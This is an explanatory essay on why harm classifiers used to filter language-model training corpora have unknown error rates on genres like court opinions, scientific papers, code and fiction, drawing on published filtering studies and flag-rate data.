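# Estimating the error rates of harm classifiers across text genres

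## What does a harm classifier do to a mixed corpus, and what counts as an error?

A large language model learns from a corpus, a collection of text that its builders assemble from web pages, scientific papers, court opinions, source code and books. The corpus is often trillions of words long, and some of it is abusive, threatening or obscene. Nobody can read it all, so many builders run a harm classifier over it, a program that scores how likely a text is to be harmful under a stated definition. They usually remove text that scores above a chosen threshold.

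Developers built many of the best-known harm classifiers to moderate online comments, so they trained them on comments. A mixed corpus also contains other genres (kinds of text with their own form and purpose), such as scientific papers and novels. Here, comments are the source genre, whose labelled texts were used to train and test the classifier, and papers and novels are target genres, to which a corpus builder later applies it. The published accuracy describes the source genre, and often nobody has measured the classifier's error rate on a target genre.

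### From a text to a deletion

Dolma, an English corpus of three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that the Allen Institute for AI released for research, has an unusually well-documented filter. The paper *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes any filter by its unit of text, scoring method and removal policy. The filter for harmful text scores each sentence with two FastText classifiers and deletes the sentences they flag. FastText is a light, fast tool that fits a linear model to the words and short word sequences in a text, here single words and adjacent pairs. It does not represent who is speaking or what came before the sentence.

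Both classifiers were trained on the Jigsaw Toxic Comments dataset, which contains forum comments with tags such as "toxic", "threat", "insult", "obscene" and "identity hate". For the "hate" classifier, every comment with a tag counted as a positive example unless its only tag was "obscene". For the "NSFW" (not safe for work) classifier, the positive examples were the comments with the "obscene" tag. The filter splits each web page into sentences, scores each sentence with both classifiers, and deletes only those that score above 0.4.

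The 0.4 came out of a budget. The team trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on text filtered at 0.4 and at 0.0004. The higher threshold removed 5.5–7.3% of the content and the lower one 29.1–34.9%, and the models trained on the more heavily filtered text generally did better on the test tasks. The team chose 0.4 anyway, since the stricter setting would have left too few tokens. Nothing in that choice depends on how many of the deleted sentences were in fact harmful. (The datasheet for the same corpus gives 1.01% of data as the share tagged toxic. A different unit or sample could account for the gap, but removal figures are slippery things.)

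The filter ran on web pages and Reddit posts. The roughly 40 million academic papers came unchanged from an already cleaned collection that the project's two leaders had released in 2023, and the team checked code only for personal data and secrets such as passwords. The filter, a classifier trained on comments, still scored a good deal of scientific and technical prose, because the largest sites in the web portion by token count are Google Patents, *Nature* and the journal publisher Frontiers.

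Corpus builders differ in how they turn sentence scores into a judgment about a whole document. Dolma mostly avoids this step by removing single sentences. But when Soldaini and colleagues compare their filters with one another, they count a document as caught if any span in it is caught. They also describe how Meta checked the data for its Llama 2 model by scoring each line and averaging the scores over each document. Meta seems not to have filtered that data for toxicity.

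On long texts, the any-sentence rule tends to flag harmless documents, while averaging tends to miss harmful ones. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless sentence in 200, independently each time. Under the any-sentence rule, it flags a harmless three-sentence comment 1.5% of the time and a harmless 200-sentence paper 63% of the time. The true figure for papers would be lower because real errors cluster, with a paper about abuse triggering many false flags and another paper triggering none. Under averaging, a paper with one harmful sentence that scores 1 and 199 others that score 0 gets a score of 0.005, which is below almost any threshold.

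Classifying tokens rather than documents can greatly change what a filter removes, as work on medical rather than harmful text shows. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a token-level classifier marks at least some tokens as medical in about 77% of documents, while a document-level classifier marks 18% of documents. Only half the tokens in that 18% are medical by the researchers' own labelling. Deleting the marked tokens therefore changes most documents slightly, while deleting the marked documents removes nearly a fifth of the corpus's documents, including the non-medical text in them.

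Some pipelines also run a test that takes little compute before the classifier. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which targets knowledge related to biological threats, passes documents with at most two blocklist terms without further checks. These make up 91.58% of the pretraining documents, and the classifier scores only the rest. A dangerous document with unusual vocabulary never reaches the classifier, so testing the classifier alone would make the pipeline look better than it is.

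Toolmakers occasionally adjust for genre by hand. *CuratorKIT* (2026) describes a toolkit for the smaller datasets used to shape a model after its main training. The toolkit accepts a text if the highest of its six toxicity scores is below 0.1, rejects it if that score is above 0.5, and can send texts in between to a language model for review. For clinical, legal or social-science text, the paper recommends raising the lower threshold to 0.2. This rule-of-thumb correction implies that harmless text in those genres scores higher. The upper threshold stays at 0.5, so the toolkit still rejects a legal text scoring 0.51 without review.

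### Who filters, and what they disclose

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) reviewed 55 technical reports on English language models and found eight strategies for keeping harmful text out of training data. Some developers use only trusted sources, such as Wikipedia, while others use word lists, website blocklists or human reviewers. They list Qwen, Gemma, Yi-Lightning and OLMo (the model family trained on Dolma) as using toxicity classifiers. They found no mention of any strategy for ten models, including Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Mixtral.

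That last list is not entirely reliable. It includes GPT-4, although Soldaini and colleagues found in OpenAI's own report that the company had used word lists and purpose-built classifiers to remove documents that broke its usage policies. The trend that Stranisci and Hardmeier describe is easier to accept. After a wave of well-documented releases around 2021, newer reports still include documentation, but only in general terms. Google's report on Gemma, for instance, covers the matter in a couple of sentences about "heuristics and model-based classifiers".

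A more recent example is Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), released in November with the company's first open-weight model. The model was trained on a mixed corpus of 23.8 trillion tokens, about 40% of them web text, 35% code and 24% science and engineering. The report covers harmful content in one paragraph, which describes automated filtering to remove NSFW material and personal information but doesn't name a classifier or give a threshold, the amount removed or an error rate.

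Reflection reports error rates for the filter that catches pages on which its text-recognition software got stuck in a loop. Of the pages this filter flagged, 89.5% were faulty. It caught 92.0% of the faulty pages and wrongly flagged 0.06% of the clean ones. The company also tested a standard set of web-quality rules on the mathematics, code and science pages in its final mixture, and found that the rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in each category. Its engineers therefore knew that a filter tuned on general web prose can misfire badly on technical text, but an outsider can't tell whether their NSFW filter did the same.

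Perspective API, the free scoring service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has run since 2017, will close after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. As of early December 2026, that leaves a few weeks to collect new Perspective scores on court opinions or fiction. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) counted 241 papers that use or study the service, 29 of which used it to filter pretraining data.

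Even for researchers with access to Perspective, a measured error rate could go out of date without notice, because Jigsaw retrained the model without changelogs. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a common benchmark, with a later version, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by a net 49%. They also note that the service scored only the first 501 characters of each input, or around eighty words. For a scientific paper submitted whole, that covers the title and the opening of the abstract.

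Detoxify, which Hartmann and colleagues call the most used open alternative, was also trained on online comments, taken from Jigsaw's three public competitions. The *CuratorKIT* toolkit uses Detoxify for its scoring. Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take their definition of harm from a written prompt, so whoever writes the prompt chooses the definition.

### Flag rates and error rates

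In an invented example, a builder runs a classifier at a fixed threshold over 10,000 labelled comments, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,250 | 8,750 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of texts that are harmful, here 10%. The flag rate is the share of all texts whose score exceeds the threshold (1,250 of 10,000, or 12.5%). Two other rates measure the classifier's mistakes. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags (450 of 9,000, or 5%), and the miss rate is the share of harmful texts that it fails to flag (200 of 1,000, or 20%). Many papers give recall, which is one minus the miss rate.

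Precision is the share of flagged comments that are harmful. Here, 800 of the 1,250 flagged comments are harmful, so precision is 64%. Precision falls when harm gets rarer, even if the classifier's false positive and false negative rates stay the same. The builder will also care about how much harmful text stays in the corpus. Of the 8,750 unflagged comments, 200 are harmful, or 2.3%.

One identity ties most of this together:

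flag rate = prevalence × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

With the numbers above, the flag rate is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.125. The builder can count every term on labelled comments, but an unlabelled corpus gives only the flag rate and leaves three unknowns: the share of texts that are harmful, the true positive rate and the false positive rate. However much unlabelled text there is, the error rates can't be calculated from the flag rate without a further assumption. If we knew that almost nothing in a genre was harmful, the flag rate would be close to the false positive rate, but it still wouldn't show how often the classifier misses harmful text.

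Stranisci and Hardmeier ran three classifiers over the same web sentences, all of which mentioned a named person. Perspective flagged 459, a tool called profanity-check flagged 2,155, and a FastText classifier trained on Jigsaw data flagged 2,649. We can't tell from these counts which classifier is the most accurate. Perspective might be missing most of the harm, or the other two might be raising thousands of false alarms.

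Of the sentences that FastText flagged, profanity-check also flagged only 35.8%, which leaves about 2,900 sentences on which the two disagree. Under any single definition of harm, one of the two classifiers is wrong about each of those sentences. Together they therefore made at least that many errors, but the overlap doesn't show how many each one made.

Sometimes the flag rate is chosen in advance. *Apertus* (2025), a multilingual model project, removed the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages, so the flag rate is 5% in both Polish and Portuguese, however common toxic documents are in either. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), on a small Hindi model, used the more common method of a fixed cut-off and set aside 498,892 of 83.6 million documents as toxic. These make up 0.6% of the documents but 1.7% of the tokens, because they are on average almost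 three times as long as the rest. Keeping them as a separate subset, as this paper did, is worth copying because someone can later label a sample and estimate how many were flagged correctly.

Conclusions about errors drawn from flag rates depend on assumptions about how much of the text is actually harmful. To test the Dolma classifier for bias against dialects, Soldaini and colleagues compared flag rates on Reddit forums for different countries. They found differences under 5% between any two forums and concluded that there was little or no bias. This conclusion holds only if the true share of toxic comments is about the same in every forum, which they explicitly assume, and if a 5% difference is small. If they mean percentage points, a gap of nearly five points would be large compared with the 5.5–7.3% of web text that the filter removed.

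Calibration concerns the scores before any threshold is applied. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match the frequency of harm, so that 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 are harmful. The calibration curve gives the share of harmful texts at each score. Someone who knew that curve for a new genre could average it over all the scores there to calculate the prevalence without labelling more texts. But scores between 0 and 1 are not necessarily probabilities. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a collection that was half toxic, and the *Apertus* team trained its classifiers on balanced sets. Few real corpora are so balanced. Where harm is rare, scores from such a classifier will tend to be too high.

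### What changes with the genre

The labelled comments might still be useful if comments and scientific papers differed in only one way. Statisticians distinguish three ways they can differ.

Under covariate shift, the mix of texts differs between genres, but a given text is equally likely to be harmful in either. The sentence "The lesion was anterior to the anus" is routine in clinical papers and rare in comment threads, but harmless in both. A classifier trained on comments may still flag it if "anus" appeared only in insults in the training data.

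Under label shift, the prevalence of harmful text differs between genres, but harmful texts look alike in both, and so do harmless ones. For example, insults like "Shut up, you idiot" might make up a tenth of the comments under political news and a thousandth of the posts on a programming help forum. Because the insults are worded the same way in both genres, the classifier is equally likely to detect them in either.

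In concept shift, the same words count as harmful in one genre and harmless in another. "Kill the parent and all its children" is a threat in an online comment, but in a source file it refers to stopping a running program and the programs it started. Labels from the first genre are then wrong for the same text in the second. A move from comments to court opinions or novels probably involves all three shifts, in proportions that nobody knows beforehand.

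Much of the concept shift comes from the difference between use and mention, that is, between saying something abusive and quoting, reporting or depicting it. A man who posts "I know where you live and I will burn your house down" is making a threat, but a judge who quotes it as evidence is not, and neither is a novelist who gives the line to a villain. Sentence-level filters make this distinction needlessly hard to draw. If a judicial opinion reads "The defendant then sent a second message" and the message follows as a separate sentence, the classifier scores the threat without its attribution, and no classifier could tell from those words alone whether they came from the judge or the defendant. The problem also occurs within comments. Hartmann and colleagues cite work in which classifiers label counterspeech (replies that quote hateful remarks to reject them) as hateful.

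Whether a flag on the judge's sentence is an error depends on the definition of harm, and definitions written for comments apply poorly to other genres. Jigsaw defines toxicity as rudeness or disrespect likely to drive people out of a discussion, which doesn't fit a court opinion because its readers aren't taking part in one. One corpus builder may want to remove threats in any setting, because a model could learn to produce them from a quotation as well as from the original, while another may want to keep the legal record whole. Both can run the same classifier on the same opinions, count errors correctly, and get different error rates. Harm therefore has to be defined before errors are counted, and the definition has to cover harmful language that is quoted or discussed as well as language used directly.

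The invented classifier has a 5% false positive rate and a 20% miss rate on comments. Run at the same threshold, it flags 9.5% of one million scientific documents, or 95,000, and 1.2% of a collection of code files. Nobody has labelled any of these texts, so the flag rates alone can't establish the false positive rate or the miss rate on either collection. The 95,000 flagged documents could all be harmless papers on hate speech, anatomy and criminal law, or they could all be abusive. The low rate for code could mean that the files contain little or no harmful content, or that the classifier misses the harmful content they do contain.

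## What happens when it reads court opinions and scientific papers?

Court opinions contain threats, slurs and accounts of violence because people go to court over such things. Judges seldom use such language themselves. Professional rules in the United States, Canada and Britain bar judges and lawyers from overtly biased speech, so a slur in a modern opinion is usually a quotation from the evidence. *Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass and colleagues, 2022) tested harm classifiers on this kind of text. It gathered about 256 gigabytes of English-language legal and government text from 35 sources, and scored sentences from Supreme Court opinions with Perspective, Detoxify, profanity-check and Toxigen. Toxigen was trained on machine-written statements about minority groups to catch prejudice that involves no slurs or swearing.

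The paper lists the scores for sentences from three Supreme Court opinions about race. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the Court held that Black Americans descended from slaves could not be citizens. In *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), it struck down a state ban on interracial marriage, quoting the ban in its opinion. In *Hunter v. Erickson* (1969), it struck down a city's rule that made fair-housing laws harder to pass than other laws.

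| Opinion | Sentence scored | profanity-check | Perspective | Detoxify | Toxigen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hunter* (1969) | The remark that a majority does not have to be shielded from discrimination | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| *Loving* (1967) | The ban on interracial marriage | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| *Dred Scott* (1857) | The holding that descendants of slaves are not citizens | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

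All four classifiers scored the *Loving* sentence, about the interracial marriage ban the Court was about to strike down, higher than the notorious racist holding in *Dred Scott*. At a threshold of 0.5, profanity-check and Detoxify flagged only *Loving*, Toxigen flagged all three sentences, and Perspective flagged *Loving* and scored *Dred Scott* right at the threshold.

Henderson and colleagues warn that a filter working on whole documents could easily delete *Hunter* and *Loving* and keep *Dred Scott*. On these scores, that would happen only with Toxigen and a threshold between 0.54 and 0.81, because the other three classifiers score the *Hunter* sentence near zero. *Dred Scott* is also a very long opinion, and another sentence in it might well score above the threshold. The scores for three sentences therefore can't fully support the warning about whole opinions, though the ranking of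 those sentences is still bad.

### Archaic language, quotation and definitions

Three different things could produce scores like these, and they call for different repairs.

The most likely reason for the low scores on *Dred Scott* is its archaic language. The Court was stating its own view, so this is use rather than mention, but a classifier trained on recent internet comments has seen very little prejudice in the prose of 1857. If so, the classifiers miss old racism because its language is unfamiliar, which is a case of covariate shift. But the sentence is also formal and free of insults, and a modern sentence in the same register might score just as low, so this one example can't show whether the age of the language or its register is responsible.

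The agreement between classifiers gives some further support. Henderson and colleagues grouped the sentences by decade and calculated Cohen's kappa for profanity-check and Perspective. (Kappa is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance.) Kappa was very low for older opinions and rose over time, as one would expect if both classifiers struggle with old prose. However, when both raters flag almost nothing, a few disagreements push kappa towards zero, so part of the trend could reflect a shortage of flagged sentences in the older decades.

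High agreement between two classifiers does not show that either is right. Detoxify and Perspective seem to agree more than other pairs, which the researchers attribute to similar training data. Two classifiers that learned from the same comments tend to make the same mistakes.

Quotation best explains the scores in *Loving*, and probably much of the pattern in civil rights opinions generally. The share of sentences in these opinions that scored above 0.5 rose sharply between 1950 and 1970, when the Court was dismantling legal segregation. The researchers also took the sentence at the 97.5th percentile of scores in every opinion since 1875, which is high for its opinion but not among the most extreme. The average score of these sentences began to rise in the late 1940s, with the civil rights era. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), which ended official school segregation, that sentence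 scored 0.535 on Perspective, so a filter that drops any document with a sentence above 0.5 would have dropped the opinion.

The researchers think that many of the flagged sentences quoted or described racist laws that the Court then struck down. This is plausible, but they didn't count how many were quotations. Archaic language may also contribute, here by raising scores. "Negro" and "colored" were ordinary words in the opinions of the period, and a classifier whose training data contained them mostly in abusive comments could flag a sentence that quotes nobody. Labelling a sample of sentences from 1950 to 1970 as quotation or not would show how much each cause contributes.

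Whether a flag on the *Loving* sentence is an error depends on the definition of harm, as it does for any quoted threat. Henderson and colleagues find several definitions in the research literature. Some papers define toxicity by intent, as disrespect, insults or threats. Others include prejudice that a speaker expresses without noticing, as in "But where are you from, originally?" Others count any profanity, regardless of who says it or why. A judge's sentence that spells out a supervisor's slur is harmless if toxicity requires intent, but toxic if any profanity counts. Better training on old prose would not settle which definition to use.

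The *Hunter* sentence is in plain modern English and doesn't quote a racist law, so neither of the first two causes explains why Toxigen gave it 0.81 when no other classifier went above 0.05. The researchers attribute such gaps to conceptual differences between the classifiers. This may be right, because Toxigen looks for implied prejudice and the sentence might sound dismissive when read alone. But in the opinion, the Court was explaining why a rule that looked neutral fell hardest on minorities. It is hard to think of a definition of harm that would include that explanation, so the score looks more like an ordinary false positive than a difference in values.

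### Adding the surrounding sentences

If a quotation misleads a classifier when scored alone, including the surrounding text should help. Henderson and colleagues took the 5,000 sentences that Toxigen scored highest and rescored each one with the two sentences before it and the two after. Scores fell by an average of 55 to 57 percentage points (95% confidence interval). A sentence that scored 0.90 alone would typically score about 0.35 with context, below a threshold of 0.4.

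Some fall was inevitable because the researchers had chosen sentences with extreme scores, and almost any change to such a sentence will lower its score. That probably doesn't explain a drop this large. The added context may also have helped Toxigen distinguish quotations from direct statements, in which case the scores of mentions should fall while those of true uses stay high.

The examples in the paper's appendix don't follow that pattern. The dissent in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896) describes the Chinese as a race "so different from our own" that the law denied them citizenship. The researchers mark this passage as a true use, and its score falls from 0.78 to 0.03. The score of a passage they mark as a mention, in which *Loving* quotes the marriage laws, falls only from 0.82 to 0.40. The score of a lawyerly joke that ranks the expert witness as the worst kind of liar falls from 0.91 to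 0.00. Context did seem to correct one score, that of a dry passage about government aid to religious schools, which falls from 0.77 to 0.01. But a classifier that lowers every score when the text gets longer will correct some false positives by accident and will also miss more real abuse.

These are a few examples from one classifier, and the researchers picked the *Plessy* passage by hand. The examples still make it risky to apply an error rate measured on one unit of text to another. Soldaini and colleagues' filter for Dolma scores single sentences without their context. A filter that scores paragraphs with the same classifier and threshold would probably flag fewer quotations but also less abuse.

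The right unit depends partly on the model that will learn from the text. Henderson and colleagues point out that some models of the time could take in at most 512 tokens at a time. If a quoted tirade fills most of that space, the model misses the judge's framing and learns from the quotation much as it would from the original. Models with longer contexts have less of this problem, which strengthens the case for keeping quotations in legal text.

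### The flag rates of papers, web pages and code

For scientific papers, the best evidence is a comparison of whole corpora. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) ran the same two tests on ten corpora used to train language models and related systems. The first test used a classifier from the profanity-check family, a simple model trained on 200,000 examples from Wikipedia and Twitter. They applied it to each sentence and counted a document as toxic if it flagged any sentence. The second test used a list of offensive words, and a single match was enough to count a document as toxic. The table shows five of the ten corpora, with their median document lengths.

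| Corpus | Kind of text | Median length in tokens | Flagged by classifier | Flagged by word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | Web pages | 634 | 16.47% | 13.8% |
| C4 | Web pages, already filtered with a word list | 227 | 5.75% | 0.01% |
| S2ORC | Scientific papers | 4,538 | 10.52% | 16.55% |
| peS2o | Scientific papers, a cleaned version of S2ORC | 4,582 | 9.56% | 17.0% |
| The Stack | Source code | 430 | 1.16% | 1.85% |

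The word list ranks peS2o, a corpus of scientific papers, as the most toxic of all ten corpora, ahead of everything scraped from the open web. Elazar and colleagues call this surprising "as it is not a web-based corpus". But the classifier ranks OpenWebText first, with the papers well behind it. Neither ranking is worth much until we account for text length.

The any-sentence rule flags long documents more often, as the earlier example of a 200-sentence paper showed. If the classifier flags each sentence with probability *p*, independently, the chance of at least one flag in a document of *n* sentences is

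1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Here (1 − *p*)^*n* is the chance that every sentence passes. If a sentence is roughly 25 tokens long, the median OpenWebText page has about 25 sentences, the median peS2o paper about 183, and the median file in The Stack about 17. A *p* of 0.71% gives OpenWebText a flag rate of 16%, close to the real one. With the same *p*, the flag rate would be 73% for papers and 11% for code. Papers would be flagged more often because they have more sentences, even though the content of those sentences is no worse.

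The actual rate for papers is 9.56%, so the classifier must flag their sentences much less often. Running the formula backwards gives a *p* of about 0.055%, or one sentence in 1,800, against one in 140 for OpenWebText. That is a thirteen-fold difference, where the document flag rates differ by less than a factor of two. (The assumed 25 tokens cancels out of the comparison, as long as sentences are about equally long in both genres.)

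The Stack's document flag rate is about an eighth of the rate for papers, but its files are also about a tenth as long. The same calculation gives an implied *p* of 0.07% for code, slightly higher than for papers. I wouldn't rely on that figure, because source code has no sentences in the usual sense, and the result depends on where the software split it. Still, one would expect a low flag rate from such short files, even if the classifier were at least as likely to flag a line of code as a line of a paper.

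Length also seems to explain the gap between the two web corpora. The classifier flags almost three times as many OpenWebText pages as C4 pages, and the OpenWebText pages are almost three times as long. The implied *p* is about 0.7% in both. C4's word-list filter, which nearly eliminated matches with the researchers' list, appears to have had little effect on the classifier's results.

The formula does not account for the clustering of flags in real documents, which has a large effect in the word-list counts. peS2o contains about 1.4 offensive words per 10,000 tokens. If these were scattered at random, they would appear in about 46% of papers of median length, but the list flagged only 17% of papers, with an average of just over four matches in each. Because of this clustering, the values of *p* above are probably too low for every corpus, and the comparisons between corpora are approximate.

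The word-list counts can also be compared without the formula. OpenWebText has about 4.8 offensive words per 10,000 tokens, peS2o 1.4 and The Stack 0.6. Scientific papers therefore have less than a third as many offensive words per token as web pages, although the list flags a larger share of the papers. A builder who compared only the document rates would conclude that papers need more filtering than the web, and would discard whole papers because of one or two words.

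Many of those words are surely harmless in context, since medicine and linguistics need vocabulary that a blocklist forbids. An older study of C4, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), sampled 100,000 documents that the dataset's word list had removed and sorted them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual, and others covered science, medicine and health, or law and politics. The researchers also checked a small sample by hand and found that 22% of the removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual. They recommended against using word lists to filter web text at all. The 69% of documents outside the sexual clusters is not a false positive rate, though, because a cluster about medicine can still include an abusive page.

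The Supreme Court study reports scores and disagreements between classifiers, and the comparison of corpora reports flag rates, but none of these figures are error rates. To measure error rates, someone would have had to judge a random sample of the sentences, including unflagged ones, against a definition of harm.

Elazar and colleagues measured the precision, but not the recall, of a different filter on the same corpora. They searched for phone numbers with a fixed text pattern and checked up to 100 matches in each corpus by hand. The matches were phone numbers 92% of the time for the web pages in C4, but only 9% of the time for the code in The Stack, because code is full of other long numbers. In peS2o, the pattern matched part of an ethics board's approval number. Nobody ran the equivalent check on the toxicity flags, so we don't know whether their precision is any more consistent across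 genres.

### The nearest studies with labels

No study, even from 2025 or 2026, appears to have used human labels to measure a harm classifier's false positive and miss rates on court opinions or scientific papers. Several come close, using text from the same fields or long web documents.

Luo, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection*, collected sentences from peer reviews of scientific papers. Undergraduates picked candidate sentences, and senior researchers labelled them, keeping only the 313 on which they agreed. Of these, 131 were toxic and 182 were not. Perspective's scores averaged 0.03 and never exceeded 0.32. At a threshold of 0.4, it therefore flags none of the sentences, which gives it a false positive rate of 0% and a miss rate of 100%.

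That miss rate mostly reflects how the researchers defined toxicity. They counted a sentence as toxic if it was emotive, unconstructive, excessively negative or a personal attack. One of their examples is "The analysis is shallow," which few people would want a comment filter to remove. Even with the threshold lowered to between 0.006 and 0.06, where Perspective did best, its agreement with the human labels reached a kappa of only about 0.25.

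When the researchers asked GPT-4 only whether each of the same sentences was toxic, its answers had a kappa of 0.06 with the human labels. When they spelled out their four categories, kappa rose to 0.56. The model and the text were the same both times, so the definition accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

A similar mismatch explains some very low scores in medicine and law. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on the kind of prompts people send to chatbots and reported F1, an average of precision and recall that is near zero if either of them is. Detoxify scored 1.5% on medical prompts and 0.0% on legal ones, and Perspective scored 1.0% and 0.0%. Both tools scored around 70% on an older benchmark of openly abusive text. They almost certainly missed nearly every harmful medical and legal prompt.

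But these prompts contain no abuse. GPT-4o wrote the harmful ones around technical terms, for a project that aimed to hide real risks behind jargon. One legal prompt is a question about how to use jury selection to keep out jurors with diverse viewpoints. Filters for dangerous biology papers likewise screen for hazardous knowledge rather than abuse. WildGuard, a classifier built on a language model to screen chatbot conversations, reached an F1 of 81.0% on the medical prompts and 88.0% on the legal ones, so a tool with a suitable definition of harm can do the task. The labels are weaker than they look, though, because three language models supplied them and experts checked only the financial part of the test set. Choi and colleagues argue that the close agreement there supports the medical and legal labels too, which is plausible but untested.

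F1 hides the trade-off between false positives and misses, but *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports the two rates separately. OpenAI's moderation tool wrongly blocked 2 of 1,000 benign clinical questions, a false positive rate of 0.2%, and let through 594 of 1,100 high-risk medical queries, a miss rate of 54.0%. Three small guard models caught more of the high-risk queries but had higher false positive rates: 3.8% for Granite Guardian, 5.3% for ShieldGemma and 7.4% for Llama Guard. These rates, measured against the benchmark's labels, show how widely tools can differ on one kind of medical text. But clinical papers are very different from patients' questions, since they are many times longer and don't ask for anything.

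The closest match to corpus filtering is Microsoft's *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025), in which two experts labeled 491 whole web pages. Their scheme has a "topical" category for pages that discuss a harmful subject without promoting it, such as medical advice, academic analysis and news reports. Topical pages do not count as toxic, so the labels distinguish use from mention. To score a page with Perspective, the researchers cut it into 500-character pieces and took the highest score, with a threshold of 0.4.

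Perspective's precision was 0.80 and its recall 0.51, so it missed 49% of the toxic pages. The paper gives no false positive rate, but its counts of toxic pages imply roughly 7%, if no page appears under two kinds of harm. Many of the misses occurred because the scheme covers conspiracy theories and illegal activity, which Perspective wasn't designed to detect. The researchers had first used a language model to select pages that touched on harmful subjects, so the 7% applies to difficult pages, and the rate on ordinary ones is probably lower. They don't report results for medical or academic pages separately.

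Their own classifier, GPT-4o with a detailed set of instructions, had a precision of 0.89 on sexual content but only 0.73 on hate and violence. They attribute the difference to pages that report a hateful statement or a violent incident without endorsing it. GPT-4o is far more capable than the four models in the Supreme Court study and had written instructions to separate discussion from promotion, but it was still wrong about more than a quarter of the pages it flagged for hate or violence.

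## What happens when it reads novels, old newspapers and code?

The training data came from comment threads, where a person who typed an insult usually meant it. Reporters who quote a threat usually say who made it and what came of it, but novelists often don't provide that context. In a novel, a villain may rant for a page without correction, and a narrator may describe a killing without expressing disapproval.

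### Fiction

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) reports that Perspective gave a score of 0.5 or higher to 9.1% of a random sample of 100,000 sentences from BooksCorpus, the roughly 7,000 English books that OpenAI used to train its first GPT model. The paper's figures for two web corpora are lower, at 2.1% and 4.3%, but they count whole documents, so they are a poor comparison for a rate per sentence.

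The OpenWebText flags imply a rate of about 0.7%, the nearest sentence-level figure for web pages. Those flags came from a different classifier, but that probably doesn't explain a gap this wide, because Perspective flagged far fewer web sentences than profanity-check when Stranisci and Hardmeier ran both on the same text.

A novel has thousands of sentences, so at this rate a filter that removes every document with a flagged sentence would remove almost all novels, even if the flags cluster in angry and violent scenes.

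Nobody labelled the sample, so the 9.1% is only a flag rate. The paper includes two of the flagged passages. The one that scored 0.98 is a speech in which a character named Carlos shouts insults at another man. The one that scored 0.84 is narration in which Jessica notices a look in Kyle's eyes that the narrator compares to a serial rapist's hunger, but nobody insults or threatens anyone.

Perspective defines toxicity as rudeness likely to make people leave a discussion, which fits neither passage. If the definition depends on what the speaker means within the story, Carlos's speech is abuse and the line about Kyle is not. If it depends on the effect on a reader who has survived an assault, the line about Kyle may be worse. A corpus builder may care only whether a model trained on the text will start producing abuse.

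Gehman and colleagues found that the model trained on these books needed fewer attempts than models trained on web text to produce something that Perspective scored as highly toxic, and they suggest that the books are the reason. But Perspective scored both the books and the model's output. A model trained on novels writes dialogue like that in novels, so any false positives on fiction would inflate the measured toxicity of both.

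A builder who can't decide in advance whether depictions of abuse and violence count as harmful can give them separate labels. They can then use the same labelled sample to calculate error rates with depictions counted as harmful or as harmless.

*How Hateful are Movies?* (von Boguszewski, Moin and colleagues, 2021) collected 10,688 subtitles from six films, including *Django Unchained* and *Pulp Fiction*. Three crowd workers labelled each line as normal, offensive or hateful, seeing the lines in order. The paper then used these labels to test classifiers trained on tweets, scoring them by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels.

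When trained on tweets, a bag-of-words model, which counts words and ignores their order, scored 0.66 on tweets but only 0.37 on film lines. BERT, a neural network that represents each word in the context of its sentence, scored 0.76 on tweets and 0.77 on film lines. Training on film lines instead raised the film-line scores to 0.64 for the bag-of-words model and 0.81 for BERT. Prevalence may explain part of the bag-of-words model's lower score on film lines, because 78% of the tweets were offensive and only 13% of the film lines were. But BERT's score didn't fall despite the same difference, so prevalence can't be the whole explanation. The FastText classifiers that filtered Dolma are closer to the bag-of-words model than to BERT, so the bag-of-words result is more relevant to filters of that kind.

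BERT succeeded under a broad definition of hate, which included a character's hateful lines even when the film condemned the character. The classifier therefore never had to distinguish depicting hate from endorsing it. If the labels had exempted depicted speech, most of its correct detections would have become false positives. Subtitles also leave out narration, which makes up much of a novel.

Fan fiction, new stories that readers write about existing characters, does have narration, and its writers often attach warnings about violence or abuse. In *If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?*, Wiegmann, Rakete and colleagues (2024) asked three people whether each of 4,135 five-sentence passages from such stories needed a particular warning. The instructions defined harm by its effect on a vulnerable reader. For the "death" warning, annotators had to answer as if they had suffered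 through a death and wanted to be warned.

The annotators often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on the same scale as kappa, was 0.35 overall. At least one annotator wanted a warning on 46% of the passages, but a majority wanted one on only 23%. The researchers used keywords to find the passages, so these shares don't describe fan fiction in general. Exactly one annotator wanted a warning on 935 passages, which count as harmful if one vote is enough but harmless if a majority is required. If a classifier flagged all of them, all 935 would be false positives under the majority rule and none would be under the one-vote rule.

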